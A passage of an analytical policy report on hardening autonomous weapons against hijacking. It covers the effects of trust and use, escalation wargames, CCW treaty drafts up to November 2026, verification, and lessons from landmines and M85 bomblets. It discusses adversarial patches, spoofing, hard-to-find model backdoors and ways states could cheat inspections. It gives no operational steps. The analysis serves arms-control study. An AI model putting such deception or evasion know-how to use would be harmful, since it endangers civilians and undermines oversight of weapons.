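The main argument against hardening is that armies use weapons more when they trust them. At present, distrust appears to hold them back. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the danger that autonomous weapons will kill friendly troops faster than people can intervene gives armies a reason to keep humans in the decision chain. Harvard's Belfer Center expects that the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding how advanced AI models work would lead American leaders to restrict such weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, probably to tasks such as collecting intelligence and laying smart mines.

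Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to study remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. An opponent could exploit the remotely operated vehicles more easily than the autonomous ones. The researchers also identified limitations that engineers would have to fix before commanders were likely to accept such systems.

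Better security seems likely to lead to more use, because it would remove one reason for holding back. None of these sources measures the effect, and it could be small because other reasons would remain. Hardening would not make an AI model easier to understand, nor would it reduce a president's fear of war with China.

More use of a weapon is less worrying if commanders trust it only as much as its performance justifies. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear forces, says people often expect too much of a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors. Later, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. Horowitz wants expectations to match performance, but says the use of AI in nuclear systems is too new for anyone to measure its effect on stability.

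A certificate or a successful test could make commanders trust a hardened weapon too much. Suppose a drone chooses ten wrong targets in every 1,000 and its supervisor catches six of them. Hardening reduces the wrong choices to five. If the supervisor now pays less attention and catches only one, four wrong attacks go ahead, the same number as before.

Better weapons could also make governments more willing to go to war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this could happen even if autonomous weapons cause no more civilian casualties than conventional forces. A government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home, so it may start more wars, and those wars may kill more people than automation saves. Weaker countries might turn to terrorism and assassination because they could no longer deter an invader by killing its troops. The problem grows as the weapons improve, so Simmons-Edler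 and colleagues argue that better machine learning can't solve it. Hardening makes a weapon more useful, so the argument applies to it too.

If automation saves soldiers' lives but makes wars more frequent, the increase in wars that would cancel the benefit depends on what share of the dead are civilians. Suppose half are civilians, and automation saves every soldier on both sides while civilian deaths per war stay the same. Wars would have to become more than twice as frequent for total deaths to rise. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of more than one-third would be enough. If only one side has autonomous weapons, the other side's soldiers still die, so an even smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

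It isn't clear that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers would die. Body armour also saves soldiers' lives, and few people object to it because it encourages war. Governments have other reasons to avoid fighting, including the cost and the danger to their own cities. But the comparison with body armour is weakest when a strong country attacks a weak one, because autonomous weapons could let the strong country invade while keeping nearly all its soldiers at home, and body armour can't.

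### When a weakness protects people

A secure weapon also obeys unlawful orders more reliably. Governments that turn on their own people need the cooperation of soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse. In Bolivia in 2019, President Evo Morales resigned after losing the support of the army and police. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to cooperate.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want safeguards against both tyrannical use and sabotage, but these aims can conflict. Under a tyrant, the saboteur may be a technician who refuses to help with a massacre. Security measures that keep out foreign hackers would probably stop that technician too.

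Obedience also has advantages, because soldiers sometimes commit crimes that nobody ordered, and a machine has no desire to rape, loot or take revenge. If undisciplined troops commit most of the abuses in a conflict, replacing them with weapons that follow lawful orders could make abuses less common. But if the orders themselves are criminal, using these weapons removes the possibility that soldiers will refuse to obey.

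Hijacking can also save lives. Ukraine protected people in Kyiv by spoofing Russian drones, and those people became less safe when Russia hardened the drones against spoofing.

People without an army might be able to use similar methods. Villagers under attack by their own government could paint patterns on their trucks to hide them from a drone's detector, which would cost far less than air defences. The protection would be unreliable, because the villagers probably wouldn't know which detector the drone used, a pattern that failed might attract attention, and the government could retrain the detector once it noticed the pattern. But even unreliable protection may be valuable to people with no other defence, and hardening would take it away. Engineers can't easily prevent this, because a detector that can find an enemy's camouflaged tank will probably also find a villager's camouflaged truck.

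Hardening therefore protects civilians when the weapons' owner is trying to avoid harming them, and endangers them when the owner is targeting them. Outside researchers face a harder choice because anyone can use what they publish. Eckersley is right that open research would help armies avoid dangerous accidents, but it would also help governments that attack civilians.

Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing which defences to study. A defence against patches that make buses look like tanks helps an army that wants to spare buses, but is of little use to a government that attacks them on purpose. Software that recognises a red cross also helps armies that want to spare medical staff, although a government that wants to kill medical staff could use it to find them. Defences against patterns that hide vehicles are riskier to publish, because they help any owner of the weapons find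 people who are trying to hide.

### A wargame at machine speed

The best-known experiment on escalation is a wargame from RAND, an American research institute, in which people made decisions for countries whose armed forces used AI. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the game, and the report's lead author, Yuna Wong, explained its design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. Every side had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

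In RAND's wargame, players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. The systems then escalated the conflict in ways the players hadn't expected and couldn't manage. The fighting eventually killed people, and the mood of the game changed as soon as it did. Wong had wondered whether a war might involve only robots destroying one another while hardly anyone noticed. RAND attributes the inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems, which hardening would not have reduced.

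One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. The weapons existed only in the scenario, so their behaviour depended on the designers' assumptions about future machines. The players also knew that nobody would really die. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends wargames with other scenarios.

A more reassuring result comes from an article in War on the Rocks, which describes nearly identical, simultaneous wargames about the shooting down of an aircraft. In some games the players learned that the aircraft was a drone, and in others that it had a crew. The results suggest that using drones can lead to less escalation than using crewed aircraft. Because the experiment had comparison groups, it is better evidence about cause than RAND's single game, but it tested how people react to losing a drone, not what happens when machines on both sides make decisions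 quickly. The two results are compatible, since a country may react calmly to losing a drone even if fast machines can still escalate a conflict until people die.

Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, explains in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) how escalation could happen without hijacking. A country that fears a sudden attack by fast weapons may decide to strike first. Fighting may move faster than political leaders can decide or negotiate. Machines may also misread signals, for instance by treating an enemy's pause as a chance to attack when it was an offer to talk.

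Laird describes another danger, nuclear escalation, as potentially the most serious. In an example set around 2030, NATO is trying to drive out a Russian invasion force and sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command centres in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of these defences and command centres, so Moscow may think NATO is trying to disarm those forces, and may use its nuclear weapons while it still can.

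In that example, NATO's weapons work as intended. Hardening them could increase the danger, because Russia would have less hope of stopping them by jamming or deception. But hardening could also make false alarms less likely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) lists brittle algorithms among the risks of escalation between the United States and China. A more robust algorithm should make fewer mistakes that look like an attack.

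Horowitz writes that software for detecting nuclear missiles would have to be trained mainly on simulated attacks and might be vulnerable to hacking or spoofing. Hardening it would therefore be valuable, but people would still need to question its warnings. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. An officer who had heard that the system was secure might have been less willing to doubt it.

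### How much extra use would cancel the gain

A simple calculation shows how safer weapons and more use could offset each other. Let the average harm that one autonomous weapon does equal 1. Hijacking causes a share *s* of this harm, and hardening removes a fraction *r* of that share. The harm per weapon is then

1 − *sr*

If use grows by a fraction *g*, total harm becomes (1 + *g*)(1 − *sr*). It returns to its original level when

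*g* = 1/(1 − *sr*) − 1

If hijacking causes 20% of the harm and hardening removes 80% of that, harm per weapon falls by 16%, and a 19% rise in use would cancel that reduction. If hijacking causes 60% of the harm, the same hardening reduces harm per weapon by 48%, and use would have to rise by 92% to cancel it. The table lists the break-even rise in use for these and other illustrative values.

| Share of harm that hijacking causes | Hardening removes 40% of it | Hardening removes 80% of it |
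|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 19% |
| 40% | 19% | 47% |
| 60% | 32% | 92% |

The share of the total risk that comes from hijacking is unknown, and wartime records are poor evidence for estimating it. The share may be small while few enemies try to deceive cameras, then quickly become much larger as more weapons depend on cameras.

The fraction that hardening removes is also uncertain. Removing 80% may be realistic for attacks through ordinary software but looks optimistic for attacks on detectors. An army could estimate the fraction by having a red team attack the weapon before and after hardening, but the fraction would probably fall as real enemies adapted.

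The calculation should include only the extra use that hardening causes. Ukraine's AI-guided strikes reportedly rose tenfold in 2026, far more than any figure in the table, but many of them might have happened without better security. But resistance to jamming was one of the main reasons for giving those drones machine vision, so hardening probably caused some of the increase.

Laxer supervision could cancel the gain even if use didn't rise. In the first example, causes other than hijacking account for 80% of the harm. If this other harm rises by a fifth, it adds 16% to the total, exactly what hardening saved. Hardening would also block hijacking that prevents harm. Suppose that people who deceive weapons currently prevent harm equal to 10% of the harm each weapon does. Hardening that blocks 80% of all hijacking would bring back 8%, and the break-even rise in use would drop from 19% to about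 9%.

Extra use could also reduce harm. If a hardened drone replaces an artillery barrage that would have killed more civilians, every additional drone saves lives, and there may be no break-even point. But if the drone enables an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened, all the harm from that attack is additional. Harm also doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of weapons, since a single accidental war between nuclear powers could kill more people than all the ordinary targeting errors in the calculation.

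## What states have agreed about securing autonomous weapons

In 2019 governments agreed to consider the risk of hacking when they develop autonomous weapons. They have spent years drafting rules for these weapons, but have agreed on almost nothing more about hacking since then. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members first asked for a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts now drafts the rules and decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a text.

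### The principle on hacking

The CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under one of them, a state that develops or acquires an autonomous weapon should consider physical protection and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". It should also consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapon.

The principles are not binding, and a state can follow this one merely by considering security. A defence ministry could commission a study of the hacking risk and still buy the unprotected drone. The principle sets no standard to meet and does not require states to report to anyone. A false satellite signal is clearly data spoofing, but it is less clear whether the term covers a printed patch, because the camera accurately records a real pattern on the roof of a bus.

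Even a weak principle may help an official request money to hire a red team. In September 2026, India told other delegations that the expert group's newer text builds on the eleven principles and makes them concrete, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the drafts were less concrete about hacking than the principle was.

### What the drafts contained

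From 2024 to 2026 the experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on "elements of an instrument", where an instrument can be any agreed document, binding or not. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no measure against hacking, spoofing or jamming, but several of its measures would limit what a hijacker could do.

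| Measure in the December draft | How it could help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter | A deceived weapon cannot attack outside it | Spoofing can give the weapon a false position |
| Make sure the weapon can be deactivated in time, or deactivates itself | Operators can stop an attack that has gone wrong | An enemy can jam the order, or forge one to disable the weapon |
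| Stop the system from significantly changing its own mission without a human | Learning during the mission cannot add new targets | An intruder can change the mission instead |
| Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | Testers could include attacks by an enemy | Nothing requires them to |
| Limit the number of attacks it can make on its own | One hijacked weapon can do only so much damage | Many weapons may share the same flaw |

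All five are things that states "should" do. Limiting the number of attacks helps whether the weapon goes wrong because of an enemy, a bug or unfamiliar terrain. But it makes no difference for a drone that destroys itself on impact, since it can attack only once anyway.

The July 2026 draft came closer to a security requirement. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), one paragraph required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable environments.

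Those four words have some bearing on security, though none of them means it. A weapon that an enemy can steer with a printed pattern is not predictable in any useful sense. Records that let investigators trace an error to its cause would help them find out whether somebody had interfered. Reliability helps least, because a state could demonstrate it with ordinary images and learn nothing about the worst case.

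### What survived in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. Some delegations objected that the disputed terms were not agreed in the laws of war and had no shared interpretation. The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records that on 3 September In den Bosch tried to save the paragraph by explaining what each concept required. The chair also weakened the paragraph, so that states would have to ensure only that a weapon could be understood, and no longer that people understood it.

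Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all four terms, along with references to design and development, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. In den Bosch's summary, given the following week, is consistent with that account. It describes measures at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects, and includes none of the four terms. France told the same meeting that the technical characteristics of tests were among the subjects still missing. None of these accounts mentions a safeguard against hacking, so the 2019 principle appears to be the CCW members' only agreement on the subject.

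Losing the references to design and development matters for security because poisoned data and backdoors get into a weapon long before anyone uses it. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted that In den Bosch had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Under the December version of that paragraph, states were not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Armenia regretted that the September draft did not address transfers or the diversion of weapons to others, which the 2019 principle had touched on. The UN human rights office has similarly warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

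The group did settle which weapons the text covers. The chair, In den Bosch, explained on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, the Altius drone would presumably be covered even while its operators approve every strike. The chair also distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group picked out by the people planning the attack. A drone hunting for armoured vehicles across ten kilometres of countryside is covered, but one sent after a particular formation seems not to be. This distinction has little to do with security, since an enemy who can shift a tracker's bounding box onto a neighbouring car can redirect either drone.

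The text requires human control and judgement so that attacks comply with the laws of war. Italy noted that people can exercise both directly or indirectly. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read this as requiring constant direct control in every phase of an attack. A crew that chose the area and the type of target an hour earlier might therefore satisfy the requirement, even though nobody in the crew would be watching when the drone encountered an adversarial patch.

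The document is not binding, as Reuters reports in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its main purpose was to give the CCW's members a basis for further work at their Review Conference in November.

### The November conference

Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In a working paper of 4 November, the United States instead proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document, according to a Bulgarian news report, Vesti's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* ("US will block the global ban on killer robots").

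Support for a treaty was wide, though the published counts measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, including 70 CCW members, or 55% of the CCW's membership. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states that support a binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference, gives a lower figure that may cover only CCW members. Under the consensus rule, majority support was not enough.

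The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports. Julien Thöni, the conference's president, told reporters that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

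The treaty's supporters got a much shorter timetable than the United States had proposed, but no promise that the result will be binding. If the group's recommendation also needs consensus, the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

### What each side expects of safeguards

The United States relies partly on good engineering to argue that existing law is enough. Its November paper argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy, used appropriately, can lower the risk to civilians. Some systems do lower that risk, such as software that calls off a missile when it detects a red cross. Whether a drone that chooses which vehicles to attack also lowers it depends on how the drone behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it. An agreed standard of reliability would have made the American argument easier to believe. Human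 Rights Watch does not say which state asked for that term to be removed, but the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 already requires resilience against attack, so any objection from Washington is probably to an international rule rather than to securing the weapons.

The American paper argues more convincingly that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. Attacks on AI change quickly, so a protocol that specified today's standard attacks would soon be out of date. This is a reason to keep the technical details out of a treaty, but not to leave out security altogether. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is open to combining it with politically binding parts. A protocol could require states to test their weapons against an adapting enemy, and experts could describe how in a separate document that they revise each year.

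Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. That approach would leave hardening entirely to the weapon's owner. Russia's own long-range drones illustrate the drawback. Protecting them against jamming kept them flying towards Kyiv but did not make them better at finding military targets.

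States that want a treaty, such as Austria and South Africa, would make safeguards one duty among several, as would the ICRC, which explains this approach in most detail. The ICRC wants states to keep a ban on weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit, and it treated the requirements of predictability and reliability as a way of implementing that ban. A strict reading of the ban might exclude any learned detector that an enemy can deceive, which is close to Eckersley's advice. But armies have always faced decoys, and the law does not forbid every attack in which the enemy might have used one. States would need to decide how much deception a commander must anticipate, and hardening would then help a weapon meet that standard.

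The ICRC also wants two rules that hardening could not replace: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a requirement that the rest target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To illustrate the second rule, it describes a civilian bus that soldiers borrow and then return. A weapon ordered to attack the bus might recognise it perfectly and still strike after its return. The rule would prevent that attack, but it would not stop someone from making the bus look like a tank.

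Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot meaningfully control. It supports safeguards too, and its *Box IV* (March 2026) asked states to turn the draft's measures on testing, legal review and training into binding duties. Hardening could help meet the demand for control, since a crew does not control a drone that an enemy can take over. It does not answer the objection to machines deciding to kill people, which applies even to a perfectly secure weapon that selects and kills the right soldier.

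Progress in hardening would therefore weaken some of the critics' arguments more than others. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as weapons that target people. Better engineering might one day take some weapons out of the first category, but it would not take any out of the second.

### What an inspector could check

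An agreement on hardening would be more useful if states could check whether others were keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, but a drone looks the same whether or not its detector has been hardened. Even the detector's file may be the same size, with only the numbers in it changed.

Giving inspectors the model file would allow the most thorough test, because they could run white-box attacks on it. But they would also learn how to make an adversarial patch that works against the weapon. The state still could not prove that the weapon was safe, because some backdoors are practically impossible to find even with full access to the model.

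The state could keep the model file sealed, run the inspectors' images through the model and show them only its answers. Those answers could still help somebody build a substitute model, so the state would want to limit how many it gave. The inspectors would also have to keep their images secret until the test, because it is easy to harden a model against attacks known in advance, as Tseng and colleagues found with Go.

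Reporting only the best result would be another way to cheat. Suppose the rule is 300 trials without a wrong attack, which a weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing. If a state tests 20 equally poor versions and submits whichever passes, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.951²⁰

or about 63%. An agreement would need to make states declare every attempt, and somebody would have to check that they had.

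After the test, the state could load a different file. Inspectors could record the tested file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software in weapons in service. But legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so an army that has to keep retraining its detectors against new disguises, as in Ukraine, might need a new inspection every month. The inspectors would also need a trustworthy way to read the file, since the weapon's own computer could report a false fingerprint.

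A treaty on human control would be hard to verify for much the same reason. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval can depend on a small change to its program, which an inspector could miss as easily as they could miss a weak detector. Difficulty of verification is therefore a poor reason to prefer either hardening or a treaty over the other. States have not yet accepted even modest disclosure. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, and the December draft made exchanges about legal reviews voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

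Inspectors would have a better chance of verifying ordinary software. A computer can check the proof of a microkernel like the one in the HACMS helicopter, and a state could show others the kernel and its proof while keeping the detector secret. Having the helicopter's source code did not help its red team. Inspectors could also examine hardware, such as antennas that filter out false satellite signals, along with contracts and records of test flights. These would show how much effort an army had made, but not how its detector responded to a new adversarial patch. Inspectors would also still have to confirm that the aircraft was running the proven kernel.

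### Exchanging tests, practices and warnings

Diplomats can turn to confidence-building measures when full verification isn't feasible. Puscas notes in *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that these have included exchanges of information and limits on military activity. Puscas lists deliberate attacks on AI among the risks that such measures might address, and warns that systems that aren't robust enough can malfunction in ways that lead to miscalculation. Puscas describes the risks but leaves the choice of measures to governments.

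The mildest option is for states to share their practices with one another. The United States told the September meeting that voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their legal obligations would build confidence and inform the drafting. India also wanted the group to be a place for sharing good practice. Such exchanges take little effort and could help a small army that has no red team, but governments choose what to present and will probably leave out their failures.

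Shared test methods look more useful. DARPA has already published tools for attacking and defending models, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to agree on testing standards that each would apply at home. In a 2025 working paper, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), Brazil suggested a robotics standard from the IEEE, an engineers' association, as a building block for confidence-building measures. Methods are safer to share than results because most attack techniques are already public, whereas an enemy that learns a particular detector fails in fog knows when to move its tanks. If states share only methods, rivals have to take the results on trust. But the main gain would come from armies finding flaws in their own weapons, which they have reason to do whether or not anyone else believes their results.

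UNIDIR also runs workshops that could include hijacking. It held four during the September session, in which delegates discussed realistic uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. A scenario in which an enemy deceives a drone would raise the question of how to divide responsibility, which the December draft does not resolve. Under that draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their own decisions about these weapons. If an enemy's patch makes a drone attack a bus, the passengers' deaths result from both the enemy's decision to use the patch and the owner's decision to send out a drone that was easy to deceive.

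States could also set up a channel for reporting incidents. The December draft asked each state to have an internal system for investigating and reporting possible violations of the laws of war, but did not ask states to warn other governments. A warning could matter a great deal when a weapon strays across a border, as Ukrainian drones did in the Baltic states. But the warning may come too late, because a spoofed drone's instruments show it on course.

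After the strike, the owner would have trouble convincing others that its drone had been hijacked, because a government that had ordered the attack might say the same. Releasing flight data would help if any survived, though it might expose the flaw to everyone else. Grounding all drones of the same type would be more convincing, because a government that had meant to attack would be reluctant to give them up. But the hijacker would then know that the method had worked.

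## How safer mines, cluster munitions and nuclear locks affected arms control

Engineers have built safeguards into other controversial weapons, and governments have had to decide whether those safeguards made a ban unnecessary. By the 1990s armies had landmines and cluster bomblets that were supposed to destroy themselves if they did not go off, but more than 100 countries banned them anyway. Since the 1960s many American nuclear weapons have had locks that require a code, and the United States chose to tell the Soviet Union about the locks.

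### Mines with a time limit

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and an ordinary one can stay dangerous for decades. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines in Amended Protocol II, which has 106 parties according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The protocol sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

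1. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
2. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery runs down. With both features together, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

If 10% of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in only 1% of those to keep the overall failure rate at 0.1% (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). An aircraft that scattered 10,000 mines could leave 1,000 on the ground after a month, and ten of them might still explode if stepped on after four months.

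Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless the army keeps them in a marked, fenced and guarded area. States could postpone the standard for older mines by up to nine years. Belarus made a declaration under that clause, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

More than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Canada invited them to write a treaty outside the CCW, so no single state could block it (Maslen and Herby, 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). In December 1997, 121 governments signed the Ottawa treaty, whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, including those that meet the protocol's standard.

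The United States wanted the mine ban to include an exception for its newer "smart" mines. It argued that the real danger to civilians came from mines left behind after a war, and that smart mines removed this danger by expiring within about two weeks. It also wanted to keep using them to protect anti-tank mines. Soldiers on foot can clear a path through anti-tank mines, so American forces scattered anti-personnel mines among them. *Senate Executive Report 105-21* lists permission for this use of smart mines among the exceptions that American negotiators failed to win. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, the negotiators presented five amendments as a package, including an exception for Korea and an optional nine-year delay, and the other delegations rejected them all.

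### Why a better timer was not enough

A mine with a timer still can't distinguish a soldier from a child while it is active. *Why the Ban*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), argues that no technical change could alter this. The campaign's other objection, that mines threaten communities for decades, applies much less to mines that expire. But a panel of retired officers convened by the Red Cross expected scattered mines to injure more civilians than conventional minefields, even if the mines later destroyed themselves, because armies would drop so many without marking them.

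The timers' reliability was also in doubt. According to court documents cited by Human Rights Watch, 40% of the anti-personnel mines from one American system were hazardous duds. That system was the subject of lawsuits and fraud allegations, so it is a poor guide to other systems. However, a former Pentagon official told the group that many officers had privately ruled out using scattered mines near their own troops.

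A total ban was also simpler to apply. Any newly laid anti-personnel mine is a violation, whereas under a technical standard somebody must first establish how well the mine's timer works. The Red Cross urged states not to let arguments about verification delay the ban. It pointed out that most countries had respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no inspection system.

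Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, which was the proposal closest to the case for hardened AI. Maslen and Herby report that the other states refused, partly because nobody believed such mines existed or were in development. A weapon with a good detector can at least try to distinguish a tank from a bus, so hardening addresses the main objection to mines better than a timer does, but it does not address the objection to letting a machine decide to kill.

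A timer is much easier to test than a detector, though. Engineers can lay thousands of mines, wait 120 days and count how many still work. An army facing a minefield wants the mines to expire, so it has little reason to interfere with the timer, but it would work hard to fool a detector.

The American approach covered some weapons that the ban did not. The Ottawa treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, including those that last for decades. According to the Heritage Foundation, an American research group, a later US policy was to give up long-lasting anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines after 2010 while continuing to develop self-destructing ones. A technical standard can therefore be useful where states won't accept a ban.

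### Leaving the Ottawa treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. These are the most withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

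The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention were responses to the threat from Russia, not to safer mines. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites the country's defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, in The Independent, reports that Poland's deputy defence minister stressed that Russia had never joined the treaty and said Poland would keep its mines in storage until there was a realistic threat of attack. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if Russia stayed out of it.

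The five countries that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 30 and 120 days still bind them. These limits, which campaigners rejected as too weak in 1996, offer much less protection than the treaty the five countries left. But they now serve as a fallback, because without them there would be no international limit on how long those countries' scattered mines could last.

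The treaty probably saved many lives before these exits. The Saltzman Institute's *Undermining the Mine Ban Treaty* says annual deaths fell from 25,000 in 1999 to fewer than 5,000 in 2022, though the 1999 figure is probably a rough estimate. Casualties have since risen, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020.

### The bomblet that failed more often than promised

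A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called bomblets, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. Israel Military Industries designed the M85 to leave fewer unexploded bomblets. One artillery shell carries 49 M85s. The shell's spin helps arm them as they fall, and a fuze should set each one off when it lands. If the fuze fails, a second device should destroy the bomblet after a short delay.

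*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the promised failure rate with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah.

| Where the figure comes from | Bomblets that failed to explode |
|---|---|
| Claims by manufacturers and several governments | Under 1% |
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% |
| First Lebanese site | At least 9.6% |
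| Second Lebanese site | 11.5% |
| Third Lebanese site | 12.2% |

The Lebanese sites were not a random sample, because clearance teams recorded only places where they had found unexploded bomblets and so missed any strike that left none. However, King and colleagues excluded shells that had failed to open properly, and the hard ground and good weather helped the fuzes work. Another group estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3% at a different site, but it had not fully cleared the ground. The average failure rate for the whole war is unknown, but a general promise of less than 1% was not credible.

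The Norwegian tests show how the self-destruct device could appear more effective than it was. Of 9,408 bomblets, 130 did not explode on impact. The device destroyed only 26 of these. It failed in nine others and could not work in the remaining 95 because they had never armed. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

Only 35 self-destruct devices therefore had to work, and nine of them (26%) failed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. The testers fired onto hard gravel, where the main fuze usually works. On soft or overgrown ground, far more bomblets would have depended on the self-destruct device.

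Defences for AI can share a weakness in the same way. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if the same adversarial patch fools both, the second detector adds no protection against it.

The low official failure rate may also have made soldiers less careful. British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, and Human Rights Watch concluded at the time that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" them into taking less care. At the assumed rate of 0.74%, about 760 bomblets would have failed. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in all, though this is only one person's recollection.

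Damage during ejection, excessive spin and the ground were enough to make the M85 fail much more often in battle than in tests, even though nobody was trying to make it fail. A detector faces similar everyday problems, and an enemy will also look for ways to fool it, so its test results could be even more misleading. An army can at least retrain a detector after it fails, but it first has to learn of the failure, which is harder than counting duds. The clearance teams could find the failed bomblets and knew that each shell had held 49, while a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle seldom leaves such clear evidence.

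Meeting the 1% failure-rate target would have answered only part of the objection to cluster munitions. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, so even at that rate about 40,000 would have remained unexploded on the ground. The other 99% would still have exploded across a wide area and could have killed anyone there.

### What the cluster munition treaty allows

The study appeared while states were negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Britain had proposed banning only bomblets without a fail-safe device, and other governments wanted to permit any weapon with a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as 1%. King and colleagues argued that nobody could verify such a limit. Governments rarely published their tests, and a favourable average could hide a bad result. Britain's defence ministry, for example, had reported a failure rate of 1.9% by combining 2.3% from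 one set of tests with 0.74% from another.

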